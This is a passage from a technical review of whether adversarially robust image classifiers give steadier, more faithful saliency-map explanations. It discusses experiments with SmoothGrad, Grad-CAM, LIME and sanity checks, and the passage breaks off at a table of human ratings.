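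The explanation with the most specific predictions comes from Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Most combinations of pixels are static, and realistic images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, among them. The gradient has a part $g_{\text{on}}$ that runs along this surface, towards other realistic images, and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ that leads away from it. Penalising the squared length of the gradient penalises both:

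$$\lVert g\rVert^2 = \lVert g_{\text{on}}\rVert^2 + \lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2$$

The network needs $g_{\text{on}}$ to tell cats from dogs, but $g_{\text{off}}$ can shrink without reducing accuracy. Training should therefore reduce $g_{\text{off}}$ first. If $g_{\text{on}}$ and $g_{\text{off}}$ start with lengths 3 and 4, $g_{\text{off}}$ accounts for 64% of the squared gradient. Reducing its length to 1 cuts its share to 10%, and the heatmap then consists mostly of changes that look like part of a real image.

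Too much robustness should therefore do harm, because once little of $g_{\text{off}}$ remains, a stronger penalty has to reduce $g_{\text{on}}$, which lowers accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training. As training put more weight on robustness, the networks first became less sensitive to changes off the surface, while their sensitivity along it stayed about the same. With still more weight, sensitivity along the surface fell together with accuracy. The gradients' resemblance to realistic image changes rose and then declined. It also declined for excessively robust models on a small-image version of ImageNet.

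The measurements depend on three other neural networks. An autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images, supplied the estimate of the surface, and an image generator supplied the reference for realistic changes. The resemblance score compares the internal responses of AlexNet, an image classifier, to the gradient with its responses to that reference. A high score means that the robust model's gradient resembles the output of a generator, but it does not show that the model relies on the highlighted pixels. Srinivas and colleagues also do not rigorously prove the central step, that robust training removes $g_{\text{off}}$ first.

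They also argue that an ideal classifier's gradient would highlight only the parts of an image that carry information about its label. In a test on handwritten digits with an irrelevant letter "A" added to each image, a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, than an ordinary network was. However, parts of the image outside the object can also carry information about the label. If most of the boats in a dataset are on water, for example, even the ideal classifier's heatmap could highlight the water.

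## How much steadier robust models' explanations are

The curvature argument implies that a single robust network's heatmaps should be steadier, but not that heatmaps will agree when the network is retrained. The effects of image noise, changes to the explainer's settings and retraining therefore need to be measured separately.

### Noise in the image

Bansal and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 1,735 images and compared input gradients before and after, using the two ordinary and two robust ImageNet classifiers from their study of explainer settings. The Spearman correlation between the gradients before and after noise was about 36 times as high for the robust networks as for the ordinary ones.

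A correlation can't exceed 1, so a 36-fold ratio means the ordinary networks' average correlation was at most 1/36, or about 0.03. The supplementary materials plot the averages as bars without printing the values, so the ratio could reflect a rise from 0.01 to 0.36 or from 0.027 to 0.97. The maps also keep the sign of each score. If noise flipped the signs at random but didn't change the sizes, the correlation would fall to about zero even though both maps highlighted the same pixels. The result still favours the robust networks, which also did better by SSIM and by the comparison of edge directions, but the size of the ratio reflects how badly the ordinary gradients did more than how well the robust ones did.

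If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a length of about 39, which is 13 times the bound of 3 used in adversarial training. The robust networks' advantage therefore extended well beyond the changes they had trained on, at least for random noise. Such noise mostly misses the few directions in which the gradient turns quickly.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* covers more ground, with a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for Imagenette. It compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. A feature map is the grid of responses that one filter produces inside the network. After the first block of layers, the smoothing step blurs each map over a 3-by-3 neighbourhood, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original maps $A$:

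$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G(A)\big)$$

where $G$ is the blur. The idea is that abrupt jumps in the early maps make the input gradient jump too.

The study measured stability by adding noise that left the predicted class unchanged, then using SSIM to compare the heatmaps from before and after. The ordinary networks' heatmaps were the least stable on all three datasets. Adversarial training made heatmaps more stable, and adding smoothing made them more stable still, most clearly on Imagenette. The study didn't test smoothing with ordinary training, so its results don't show whether smoothing would help without adversarial training.

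Its other measurements are less uniformly favourable. These are the figures for the input gradient, averaged over 1,000 test images per dataset that all three networks classify correctly:

| Dataset | Training | Sparsity (Gini index) | Output-side instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | adversarial | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | adversarial, smoothed | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
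| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | adversarial | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | adversarial, smoothed | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | ordinary | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | adversarial | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | adversarial, smoothed | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Smoothing kept nearly all of the extra sparsity. On Imagenette, adversarial training barely changed sparsity even before smoothing, possibly because the training was so mild. Under attack, the Imagenette network classified only 12% of images correctly, compared with 68% on Fashion-MNIST and 54% on CIFAR-10.

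The surprising column is output-side instability, where a lower score is better and adversarial training made things worse on every dataset. The score compares the change in the heatmap $a$ with the change in the network's logits $z$, and takes the worst case over nearby images $x'$ with the same predicted class:

$$\max_{x'}\; \frac{\big\lVert \big(a(x)-a(x')\big)/a(x)\big\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\; c\big)}$$

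The division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The study concludes that adversarial training has a hidden drawback, because explanations can fluctuate while the logits barely change.

That conclusion may be partly an artefact of the formula. Adversarial training is meant to make a model's outputs change less, which shrinks the score's denominator. For example, if a nearby image changes an ordinary network's heatmap by 0.5 in relative terms and its logits by 1, but changes a robust network's heatmap and logits by 0.2 each, the robust network's heatmap is two and a half times steadier. Yet its score is worse, at 1 compared with 0.5. Sparsity can also raise the score. A pixel whose attribution goes from 0.001 to 0.011 has a relative change of 10, while one that goes from 0.50 to 0.51 has a relative change of 0.02, although both moved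 by 0.01. Sparser maps tend to have more pixels with near-zero attributions. The SSIM results are therefore better evidence of whether the heatmap will change when the photograph does.

Smoothing undid about 65% of the deterioration on Fashion-MNIST and 79% on Imagenette, but only 5% on CIFAR-10. Replacing the Gaussian blur lowered the Imagenette score to 2.52 with a mean filter and 2.55 with a median filter, both below the ordinary network's score. The Gaussian blur's effect on Integrated Gradients for CIFAR-10 is unclear, because the paper gives the smoothed network's score as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, and the ordinary network scored 4.25.

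The faithfulness test removes the highest-scored pixels first, fills each gap with a noisy average of its neighbours, and records how far the network's performance falls. Adversarial training raised the score for Integrated Gradients from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on Imagenette, but barely changed it on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training alone improved the input gradient's score little or not at all. These scores come from different networks, and some may lose more performance than others whichever pixels are removed. Removing random pixels from each network's input images as a control would show how much of the difference comes from the heatmap.

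### Changes to the explainer's settings

A robust model could also make the choice of explainer hyperparameters matter less. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, it did so for some explainers and hardly at all for others. The middle columns below give the average SSIM between the reference heatmap and those from other settings:

| Setting changed | GoogLeNet, ordinary | GoogLeNet, robust | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, robust | Reduction in accuracy spread |
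|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad samples | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 3.8 times |
| Patch width, by one pixel | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 2.9 times |
| Patch width, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 1.5 times |
| LIME seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.2 times |
| Meaningful Perturbation seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 2.7 times |

SmoothGrad was nearly constant on the robust networks. A rough calculation connects this to their lower curvature. Suppose two SmoothGrad maps contain the same signal, with variance $S$, plus independent sampling noise with variances $N_1$ and $N_2$. If their means are equal and the small constants in SSIM are negligible, then

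$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2S}{2S+N_1+N_2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{N_1+N_2}{2S} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{SSIM}}-1$$

The right-hand side falls by a factor of about 15 for GoogLeNet, from 0.557 to 0.036, and by a factor of about 12 for ResNet-50. Under the SSIM model, 50 samples on a robust network therefore give explanations about as steady as 600 to 750 samples on an ordinary one. The curvature measurements on CIFAR-100 would predict a factor of about 18, the square of the drop in relative curvature. The effect is about the size that the theory suggests, though the agreement may be partly luck, because the networks and images are different and the SSIM model is crude.

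SmoothGrad's noise level also mattered less on robust networks. When Bansal and colleagues changed the noise level from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3, the average Spearman correlation for the robust GoogLeNet was 2.5 times that for the ordinary one. This makes sense because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so its SmoothGrad map would be the same at any noise level. The closer a network is to linear, the less its map should change with the noise level.

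For Meaningful Perturbation, the robust networks' maps were 1.4 times as consistent as the ordinary networks' across iteration counts, by SSIM, and 1.22 times as consistent across seeds, averaged over three similarity measures. These ratios are much smaller than 36, but they start from much higher similarities. Similarity can't exceed 1, so an average that rises 1.4-fold must have started at 0.71 or less, and one that started near 0.71 has little room to rise further. Across seeds, the gap between the average SSIM and a perfect score of 1 shrank five- to sixfold, from 0.26 to 0.04 on GoogLeNet and from 0.28 to 0.05 on ResNet-50.

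On the robust networks, stopping the search for a mask after 10, 150, 300 or 450 iterations gave much the same map because the search settled within about ten steps. On the ordinary networks it kept fluctuating. Increasing the blur radius from 5 to 30 made the ordinary ResNet-50's maps more scattered but the robust one's smoother and more concentrated. How different the two networks' explanations look therefore depends on the blur radius, which is a setting of the explanation method and not of either network.

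#### Patches and superpixels

With the sliding patch, robust networks lose their advantage when the patch width changes a lot. When the width changed by one pixel, they gave almost identical maps. When it changed from 29 pixels to widths between 5 and 53, the robust GoogLeNet did barely better than the ordinary one, and the robust ResNet-50 did worse.

The size of the change to the image probably explains much of this. Patches 52 and 53 pixels wide differ by 105 pixels, or 315 colour values. If covering a value changes it by 0.3, the two altered images are only about 5 apart, not far above the training bound of 3. Patches 29 and 53 pixels wide differ by 1,968 pixels, so the altered images are about 23 apart, much further than the changes used in training.

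The ordinary ResNet-50's score of 0.82 may also flatter it, because small patches can leave nearly blank maps, which SSIM counts as similar.

For LIME, the robust networks scored somewhat higher on SSIM when the seed changed, but not on all three similarity measures. Increasing the number of superpixels from 50 to 150 made no significant difference. Bansal and colleagues suggest that their robust networks resist changes to individual pixels but not to whole patches or superpixels, which is consistent with the distances above.

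#### Steadier accuracy scores

Bansal and colleagues also measured how much each image's accuracy scores varied with the setting. They report that the scores varied 2.4 times less for robust networks, averaged over explainers and over localisation error, Insertion and Deletion. This average combines a large reduction for SmoothGrad with almost none for LIME (last column of the table).

Insertion and Deletion are also awkward for comparing these networks, because both are averages of the predicted probability and robust networks are less confident. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same two designs had average confidence of 0.78 and 0.89 after ordinary training, and 0.49 and 0.56 after adversarial training. Across ten networks, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average Deletion score, almost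 regardless of the quality of the heatmaps. A less confident network has less room for its scores to vary. With LIME on ResNet-50, for example, the Insertion score varied by 0.042 on both the ordinary and the robust network, but the mean fell from 0.72 to 0.45, so the *relative* variation rose from 6% to 9%. Localisation error depends less directly on confidence, and its variation fell by a factor of about 1.8 on average.

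Smoothing can also make an ordinary network look more like a robust one. Bansal and colleagues found that the SSIM between the ordinary ResNet-50's SmoothGrad map and the robust ResNet-50's plain gradient grew with the number of samples, to about 1.4 times its value without smoothing. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, raised the similarity from 0.24 to 0.38. Neither method changes the network, so a clean-looking heatmap is poor evidence of robustness, although even a similarity of 0.38 is far from a match.

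### Whether the steadier heatmaps find the object

A steady heatmap could be steadily wrong about where the object is. Nourelahi and colleagues tested location rather than stability, with nine explainers and five network designs in ordinary and robust versions. One of their measures checks whether the highest-scored pixel falls inside the box that people drew around the main object. They used 2,000 images for each design that both versions classify correctly, and excluded images where the box covers more than half of the picture. The success rates were:

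| Explainer | GoogLeNet, ordinary | GoogLeNet, robust | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 76.4% | 85.8% | 64.5% | 86.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.2% | 86.8% | 72.3% | 86.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 92.7% | 90.9% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| RISE | 93.0% | 92.6% | 93.2% | 92.1% |
| LIME | 82.1% | 78.2% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 74.2% | 64.6% | 72.7% | 64.0% |

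RISE hides random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, weighted by the class score that each one leaves.

Robust training helped the gradient methods, most of all where the ordinary network did worst. The input gradient gained about 22 percentage points on ResNet-50 and 20 on DenseNet-161, but only 4 on MobileNet-v2 and 3 on AlexNet. Grad-CAM and RISE already did better on most of the ordinary networks than the input gradient did on any robust one, so there is little reason to retrain a network only to locate the object. Networks trained on a mixture of original and adversarial images fell between the ordinary and robust ones, with 73% and 76% for the input gradient on ResNet-50.

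Robust training made Meaningful Perturbation's maps much steadier across seeds and iteration counts, but their highest-scored pixel landed on the object less often. The maps could still be faithful if the network relies on something outside the object, but stability alone is not evidence that they are.

Nourelahi and colleagues tuned the perturbation-based explainers separately for each network. Meaningful Perturbation worked best with 10 steps on all five robust networks and with 400 or 500 on the ordinary ones. LIME worked best with 20 superpixels on three of the robust networks and with 40 or 50 on the ordinary ones. The default settings come from work on ordinary networks, so comparing the two types at those settings isn't neutral.

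### Training the network again

All the comparisons so far hold each trained network fixed, so they don't test whether two robust networks would give the same explanation. There is much less evidence on that question.

Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish three types of skin lesion, using 2,400 photographs. The robust networks' gradient heatmaps were sharper and concentrated more on the lesion. But when they trained several networks that differed only in random seed, the input-gradient and Integrated Gradients heatmaps for the same lesion both differed visibly between networks. They don't specify whether these networks were robust, so the comparison is limited evidence about how much explanations change when a robust network is retrained.

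Their comparison of different values of $\epsilon$, the size of the changes allowed in adversarial training, is more clearly about robust networks. For one photograph, the map from the network trained with $\epsilon = 1$ mainly highlighted hairs across the skin, and the focus shifted towards the lesion at larger values. A value of 4 gave fairly clear maps for three photographs and a noisy one for a fourth, and maps became very noisy at 8 and above. The best value also differed between explainers. Occlusion located the lesions well at 4.5 but not at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, while Grad-CAM gave its most informative maps at 1.5.

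"Robust" therefore covers a range of training conditions, and the hyperparameter $\epsilon$ deserves as much attention as the learning rate. How much of the variation comes from $\epsilon$ is unclear, because Margeloiu and colleagues judged the maps by eye and some of the differences may be the seed-to-seed variation they had found elsewhere. They suggest that each image may have its own best $\epsilon$, the one that gives the clearest explanation. Choosing $\epsilon$ this way would be risky because each value gives a different network. A doctor who picked the clearest map might be looking at an explanation of a model that didn't make the diagnosis.

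#### Do robust networks converge?

Work by Jones and colleagues in 2022 gives reason to hope for better agreement. They argued that robust networks trained on the same task end up with similar internal representations, whatever their design or random starting weights, so studying one would be enough to understand the others. A representation here is the list of numbers that the last layer before the classification layer produces for an image.

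Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, tested a related idea on CIFAR-10 with two ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their initial weights. Starting from random pixels, they adjusted an image until the first network represented it almost exactly like a real photograph, even though the two could look quite different. They then measured how similarly the second network represented the two images, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Two ordinary networks scored 0.56 and 0.61, depending on which came first, while two adversarially trained networks scored 0.93 and 0.94.

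This large difference matters for gradients. If a network's representation doesn't change when the image moves in some direction, every logit's gradient in that direction is zero. Two networks whose representations are unaffected by the same changes must therefore leave the same directions out of their heatmaps.

The similarity between robust networks has limits, though. When Nanda and colleagues searched for images that the first network would confuse with the original but the second would not, the scores fell below 0.1 for both the robust and the ordinary pair. On unaltered photographs, a standard measure of representational similarity was slightly lower for the robust pair (0.94) than for the ordinary pair (0.97).

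Robust networks that ignore the same things can still differ in how much they rely on the rest. Suppose two robust networks ignore the background and represent a cat identically, by its ears and whiskers. One classification layer computes $0.9 \times \text{ears} + 0.1 \times \text{whiskers}$ and the other reverses the weights. For a cat with normal ears and whiskers, both networks give the same answer, but the ears score highest in the first network's heatmap and the whiskers score highest in the second's.

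*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) found that real networks diverge at the classification layer. It compared networks of different designs at several levels of robustness, using four measures of representational similarity. On ImageNet, representations became more alike as robustness increased, by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one measure showed a significant trend. However, the networks' predictions on ordinary photographs agreed less often as robustness increased.

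Some of that disagreement is expected, since less accurate networks make more errors and those errors can differ. But Klabunde and colleagues calculated that agreement could have been much higher given the networks' accuracies. They also found that representations were about as similar for images on which two networks disagreed as for those on which they agreed, which suggests that the disagreement arises in the final layer. When they replaced the classification layers of the most robust ImageNet networks with newly trained ones, the networks agreed more often than before, and more often than ordinary networks did, despite lower accuracy. The exceptions were pairs that included a ResNet-18.

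A heatmap for a class score depends on both the representation and the classification layer, so models with similar representations can still produce different heatmaps. Gairola and colleagues had already shown with their probes how much this layer can matter.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the input gradient itself, reporting that robust classifiers have aligned sensitivities to changes in their inputs. Meyer and colleagues' bound on how far new data can move a network's weights is also somewhat encouraging, since its main term would halve if robust training cut the loss's sensitivity to the input to a quarter of its value. But the bound assumes a single minimum, so it doesn't cover two networks that start from different seeds and settle in different minima.

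None of these studies directly measured how well attributions agree between robust refits. Margeloiu and colleagues compared heatmaps by eye, Nanda and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues compared representations and predictions, and the sensitivity result concerns different robust classifiers rather than repeated training of one. A direct test would train perhaps 20 robust networks with the same $\epsilon$ and different seeds, along with 20 ordinary networks from the same starting weights. It would then compare heatmaps within each group, using images to which all 40 networks give the same label. The comparison would need rank correlation or top-k agreement, because robust networks have shorter gradients, which would make their heatmaps seem more alike under Euclidean distance.

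## Whether a stable explanation can be trusted

An explainer that shows the same bright disc for every image and every network is perfectly stable, but nobody can learn anything about a network from it. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) likewise note in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that a constant explanation minimises their own measure of instability, the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by up to a small distance.

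They therefore pair it with a measure of faithfulness, called infidelity. Let $a$ be the attribution and $I$ a change to the input, drawn at random from whatever kind of change matters to the user:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I\cdot a - (f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

For an attribution $a$, the product $I\cdot a$ estimates how much the output falls when $I$ is subtracted from the input, and infidelity is the average squared error of that estimate. In a loan model $f(x)=2x_1$, where $x_1$ is income, removing one unit of income lowers the score by 2. The gradient, $(2,0)$, gives exactly this drop, while a constant attribution of $(1,1)$ gives a drop of 1, so its infidelity is 1.

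Instability can still count against an explanation. If two seeds give different scores for the same model and the same estimand, at most one can be right. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also argues that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones. That is reasonable where sampling noise is the main problem, because a stability check removes the explanations that noise produced, but it doesn't remove the bright disc.

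### Randomising the network

A simple way to detect an explainer like the disc is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the heatmap changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in three ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the weights with random ones block by block, starting at the output and working back towards the input. Second, they randomised each layer on its own. Third, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The networks included Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

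The input gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so Adebayo and colleagues count them as passing. Guided Backpropagation, the variant that discards negative signals, barely changed no matter how many layers they randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's, also barely changed. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures very similar to the maps from these two methods.

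For Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the result depends on how the maps are compared. The maps still looked like the original bird after several blocks of weights were randomized, and the resemblance also showed up in SSIM, the comparison of edge directions and the Spearman correlation of absolute scores. The Spearman correlation of signed scores, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

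Both methods multiply by the image, which explains the resemblance. Take four pixels with values $(1,0,1,0)$. If the trained network's gradient is $(0.5,-0.3,0.4,0.2)$ and a random network's is $(-0.6,0.1,0.3,-0.4)$, the products are $(0.5,0,0.4,0)$ and $(-0.6,0,0.3,0)$. Both products are nonzero at the same two pixels, and their signs differ only at the first. Yeh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they randomised only the last layer of a ResNet-50. The correlations between gradient-based maps from before and after randomisation were between 0.10 and 0.18 with signs and between 0.57 and 0.62 without.

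SSIM is a poor guide for Grad-CAM too. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM maps stayed about as similar by SSIM as those of the two guided methods that failed. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, attribute Grad-CAM's high SSIM values to its concentrated, block-like patterns. Grad-CAM maps from two ResNet-50 networks trained on different halves of ImageNet had an SSIM of 0.87, but of the pixels among the 500 highest-scored in either map, only 11% were among the 500 highest-scored in both.

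Karimi and colleagues worried that training settings affect explanations too much, whereas an explanation fails this test when training affects it too little.

#### The task as a confounder

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that similar heatmaps may be correct for both the trained network and the one with random weights. An MNIST image contains only a digit, and a convolutional network with random weights still responds to strokes and edges, so a faithful map of either network could highlight the digit. In their causal terms, the task confounds the comparison because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses.

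They designed tasks in which the correct maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one, the network had to identify the shape, if any, added to a picture of a digit. In another, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the random one, as the plain gradient did.

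These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. They don't show that it is as sensitive as the plain gradient, because Yona and Greenfeld compared the maps by eye on only a few examples. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that nobody should debug a model with an explainer whose output doesn't depend on it, but they worry that the test may be too weak to distinguish between explainers once researchers choose the task properly.

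Sensitivity to the network's weights is too weak a test to establish faithfulness. An explainer that used the weights to seed a random heatmap would pass. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) therefore treats this sensitivity as only a necessary condition.

Hanxiao Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* uses a more demanding test, which checks whether the parts of an image that most affect the prediction also most affect the explanation. On MNIST, most explainers scored above 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. On CIFAR-10, layer-wise relevance propagation fell from 0.61 to about zero, and the best method, DeepLift, scored 0.35. But even a perfect explanation can fail this test. A linear model has the same gradient for every image, so hiding part of an image changes the prediction but not the correct explanation.

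### Smoothing makes different models look alike

Bansal and colleagues found that the more samples SmoothGrad uses on an ordinary ResNet-50, the more its map resembles the plain gradient of a robust ResNet-50, with similarity rising up to 1.4-fold. The trend held for all three of their similarity measures and for GoogLeNet.

Averaging more samples can turn scattered dots on a medical scan into the outline of a lesion. Every sample comes from the same unchanged network, so the extra samples improve only the estimate of an average. They don't show that the network's reasons are clearer than they first seemed, though people may naturally conclude this because in most measurements a picture that sharpens with more samples means better evidence.

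That average describes a slightly different model. Because differentiation and averaging can swap places,

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla f(x+u)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb E\big[f(x+u)\big]$$

where $u$ is the noise. With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred classifier, whose output is the average of $f$ over noisy copies of the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this a surrogate for the original network. A hospital that used the blurred classifier for its diagnoses would get a steadier map of the model it runs, while one that used $f$ would not.

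Ye and Farnia measured how far smoothing makes maps converge across many pairs of ImageNet networks. The overlap below is the share of pixels common to two top-500 sets, out of all the pixels in either:

| Pair of networks | SSIM, plain | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, two halves of the data | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| ResNet-50, two training recipes | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
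| ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 | 0.141 | 0.180 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.035 | 0.079 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap between two networks' maps, whether the networks were refits of one design or had quite different designs. Greater agreement between refits is therefore weak evidence that the smoothed map has captured something particular to the model. The networks may rely on the same parts of the image, with noise in the unsmoothed maps hiding the agreement, or smoothing may have removed the details in which the maps differ. Either would raise the similarity scores, so the scores can't show which happened. SmoothGrad does retain some information about the network, since its maps changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues trained the network on shuffled labels.

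### Does stability cost faithfulness?

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a model's robustness determines how robust its explanations are, so a robust model provides stable explanations without losing faithfulness. For an ordinary model, smoothing makes explanations more stable but can make them less faithful. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and report supporting experiments with six explainers and four network designs.

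Ye and Farnia derive a similar result for changes in the training data. Their upper bound on instability falls as the noise level $\sigma$ rises, while their upper bound on the distance from the plain gradient grows in proportion to $\sigma$. However, they measure fidelity by that distance, so the plain gradient is perfectly faithful by definition.

Yeh and colleagues found that modest smoothing usually improved both an explanation's stability and its fidelity, meaning how well it predicts the output. On MNIST, SmoothGrad cut the gradient's instability from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, it halved the instability, but infidelity barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.24.

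The flat-region function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ shows how both findings can be right. At $x=2$, reducing the input to 0 lowers the output by 1, while reducing it to 1.5 has no effect. The infidelity of each attribution is:

| Attribution | Score | Input reduced to 0 | Input reduced to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=1$ | 0.159 | 0.47 | 0.006 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=2$ | 0.309 | 0.15 | 0.024 |

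More smoothing makes an explanation more accurate about the effect of removing a feature but less accurate about the effect of changing it slightly. Whether a more stable explanation is less faithful therefore depends on which of these changes the user cares about.

The choice of faithfulness measure also matters in practice. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) proposes a method for stabilising attributions. The method slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explainers on the usual measures but raised it considerably on measures designed to withstand noise. An explanation stabilised against noise has a natural advantage on noise-resistant measures.

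The most faithful explanations can be the most stable on one dataset and the least stable on another. Yeh and colleagues constructed attributions to minimise infidelity when a square of the image is removed. These were the most stable of the maps compared on MNIST but the least stable on ImageNet, where their instability was 1.33, against 1.16 for the gradient.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a related result for training methods that steer a network towards the intended part of an image. One method made networks less vulnerable to misleading shortcuts but lowered the fidelity of their explanations, so a more robust network doesn't necessarily have better explanations. This doesn't contradict Tan and Tian, because resisting shortcuts is a different kind of robustness from resisting adversarial changes.

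### Explaining a robust model instead

If smoothing an ordinary network's map is risky, researchers can train a robust network and explain that instead. But its heatmaps describe the robust network, not the ordinary one it might replace. Bansal and colleagues' robust networks were also less accurate than the ordinary versions. Their robust GoogLeNet classified 50.94% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 68.86% for the ordinary version. For ResNet-50, the figures were 56.25% and 75.59%.

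The two accuracies differ by 19 percentage points, so the ordinary ResNet-50 was right and the robust one wrong on at least 19% of the images. For those images, the robust network's heatmap explains a different answer from the one the ordinary network gave. Bansal and colleagues compared explanations only on images that all four networks classified correctly, so their results leave out the cases where substituting the robust network's explanation would be most misleading.

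Newer results on smaller datasets also show large drops in accuracy. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10, from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST and from 96.3% to 70.8% on Imagenette. Smoothing the feature maps lowered accuracy by another four points on Imagenette and barely changed it on the other two. The size of the drop depends heavily on the training set-up, and the Imagenette result looks unusually bad for such mild adversarial training.

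The case for the proposal is much stronger if the robust network itself makes the decisions, because the steadier gradients then come from that network and not from a surrogate. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) suggest in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that these gradients may also be more informative. They ranked the pixels in each image by gradient size, then trained one new network on only the highest-ranked pixels and another on only the lowest-ranked. If larger gradients mark more informative pixels, the first network should be more accurate.

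For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, a new network trained on the high-ranked pixels was less accurate than one trained on the low-ranked pixels whenever under 40% of the pixels were kept. With rankings from robust ResNets, the high-ranked pixels mostly gave higher accuracy, and larger values of $\epsilon$ widened the gap. This test has a weakness, because the pattern of kept pixels can itself reveal the label. It also measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used.

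Shah and colleagues' other experiment avoids both problems. They stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square pattern in random order, and only the digit determined the label. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. But the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both the pattern and the digit, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients did not highlight the pattern either.

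Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images. The ordinary gradient is still a correct derivative. Adding a stroke to the pattern might well change the score, because the network has learned to detect digits there. But the ordinary gradient misidentifies the pixels that produced this particular prediction, while the robust network's gradient identifies them correctly.

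The robust network also makes more errors. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the error rate nearly doubled, from 24% to 44%. Other methods may lose less accuracy. The low-curvature networks of Srinivas and colleagues had comparatively steady gradients with no loss of accuracy. Chen et al. (2023), in *Robust Ranking Explanations*, train networks directly to keep the same features at the top of the ranking. They report that the explanations resist attack better and the networks retain their accuracy.

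### Perceived trust and measured faithfulness

People do prefer robust networks' heatmaps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* includes a study of 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who rated input-gradient maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images without knowing which network each came from. They used a scale from 1 to 5:

| Training | Sufficient information | Trust in the classification | Chosen as most comprehensible |
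|---|---|---|---|
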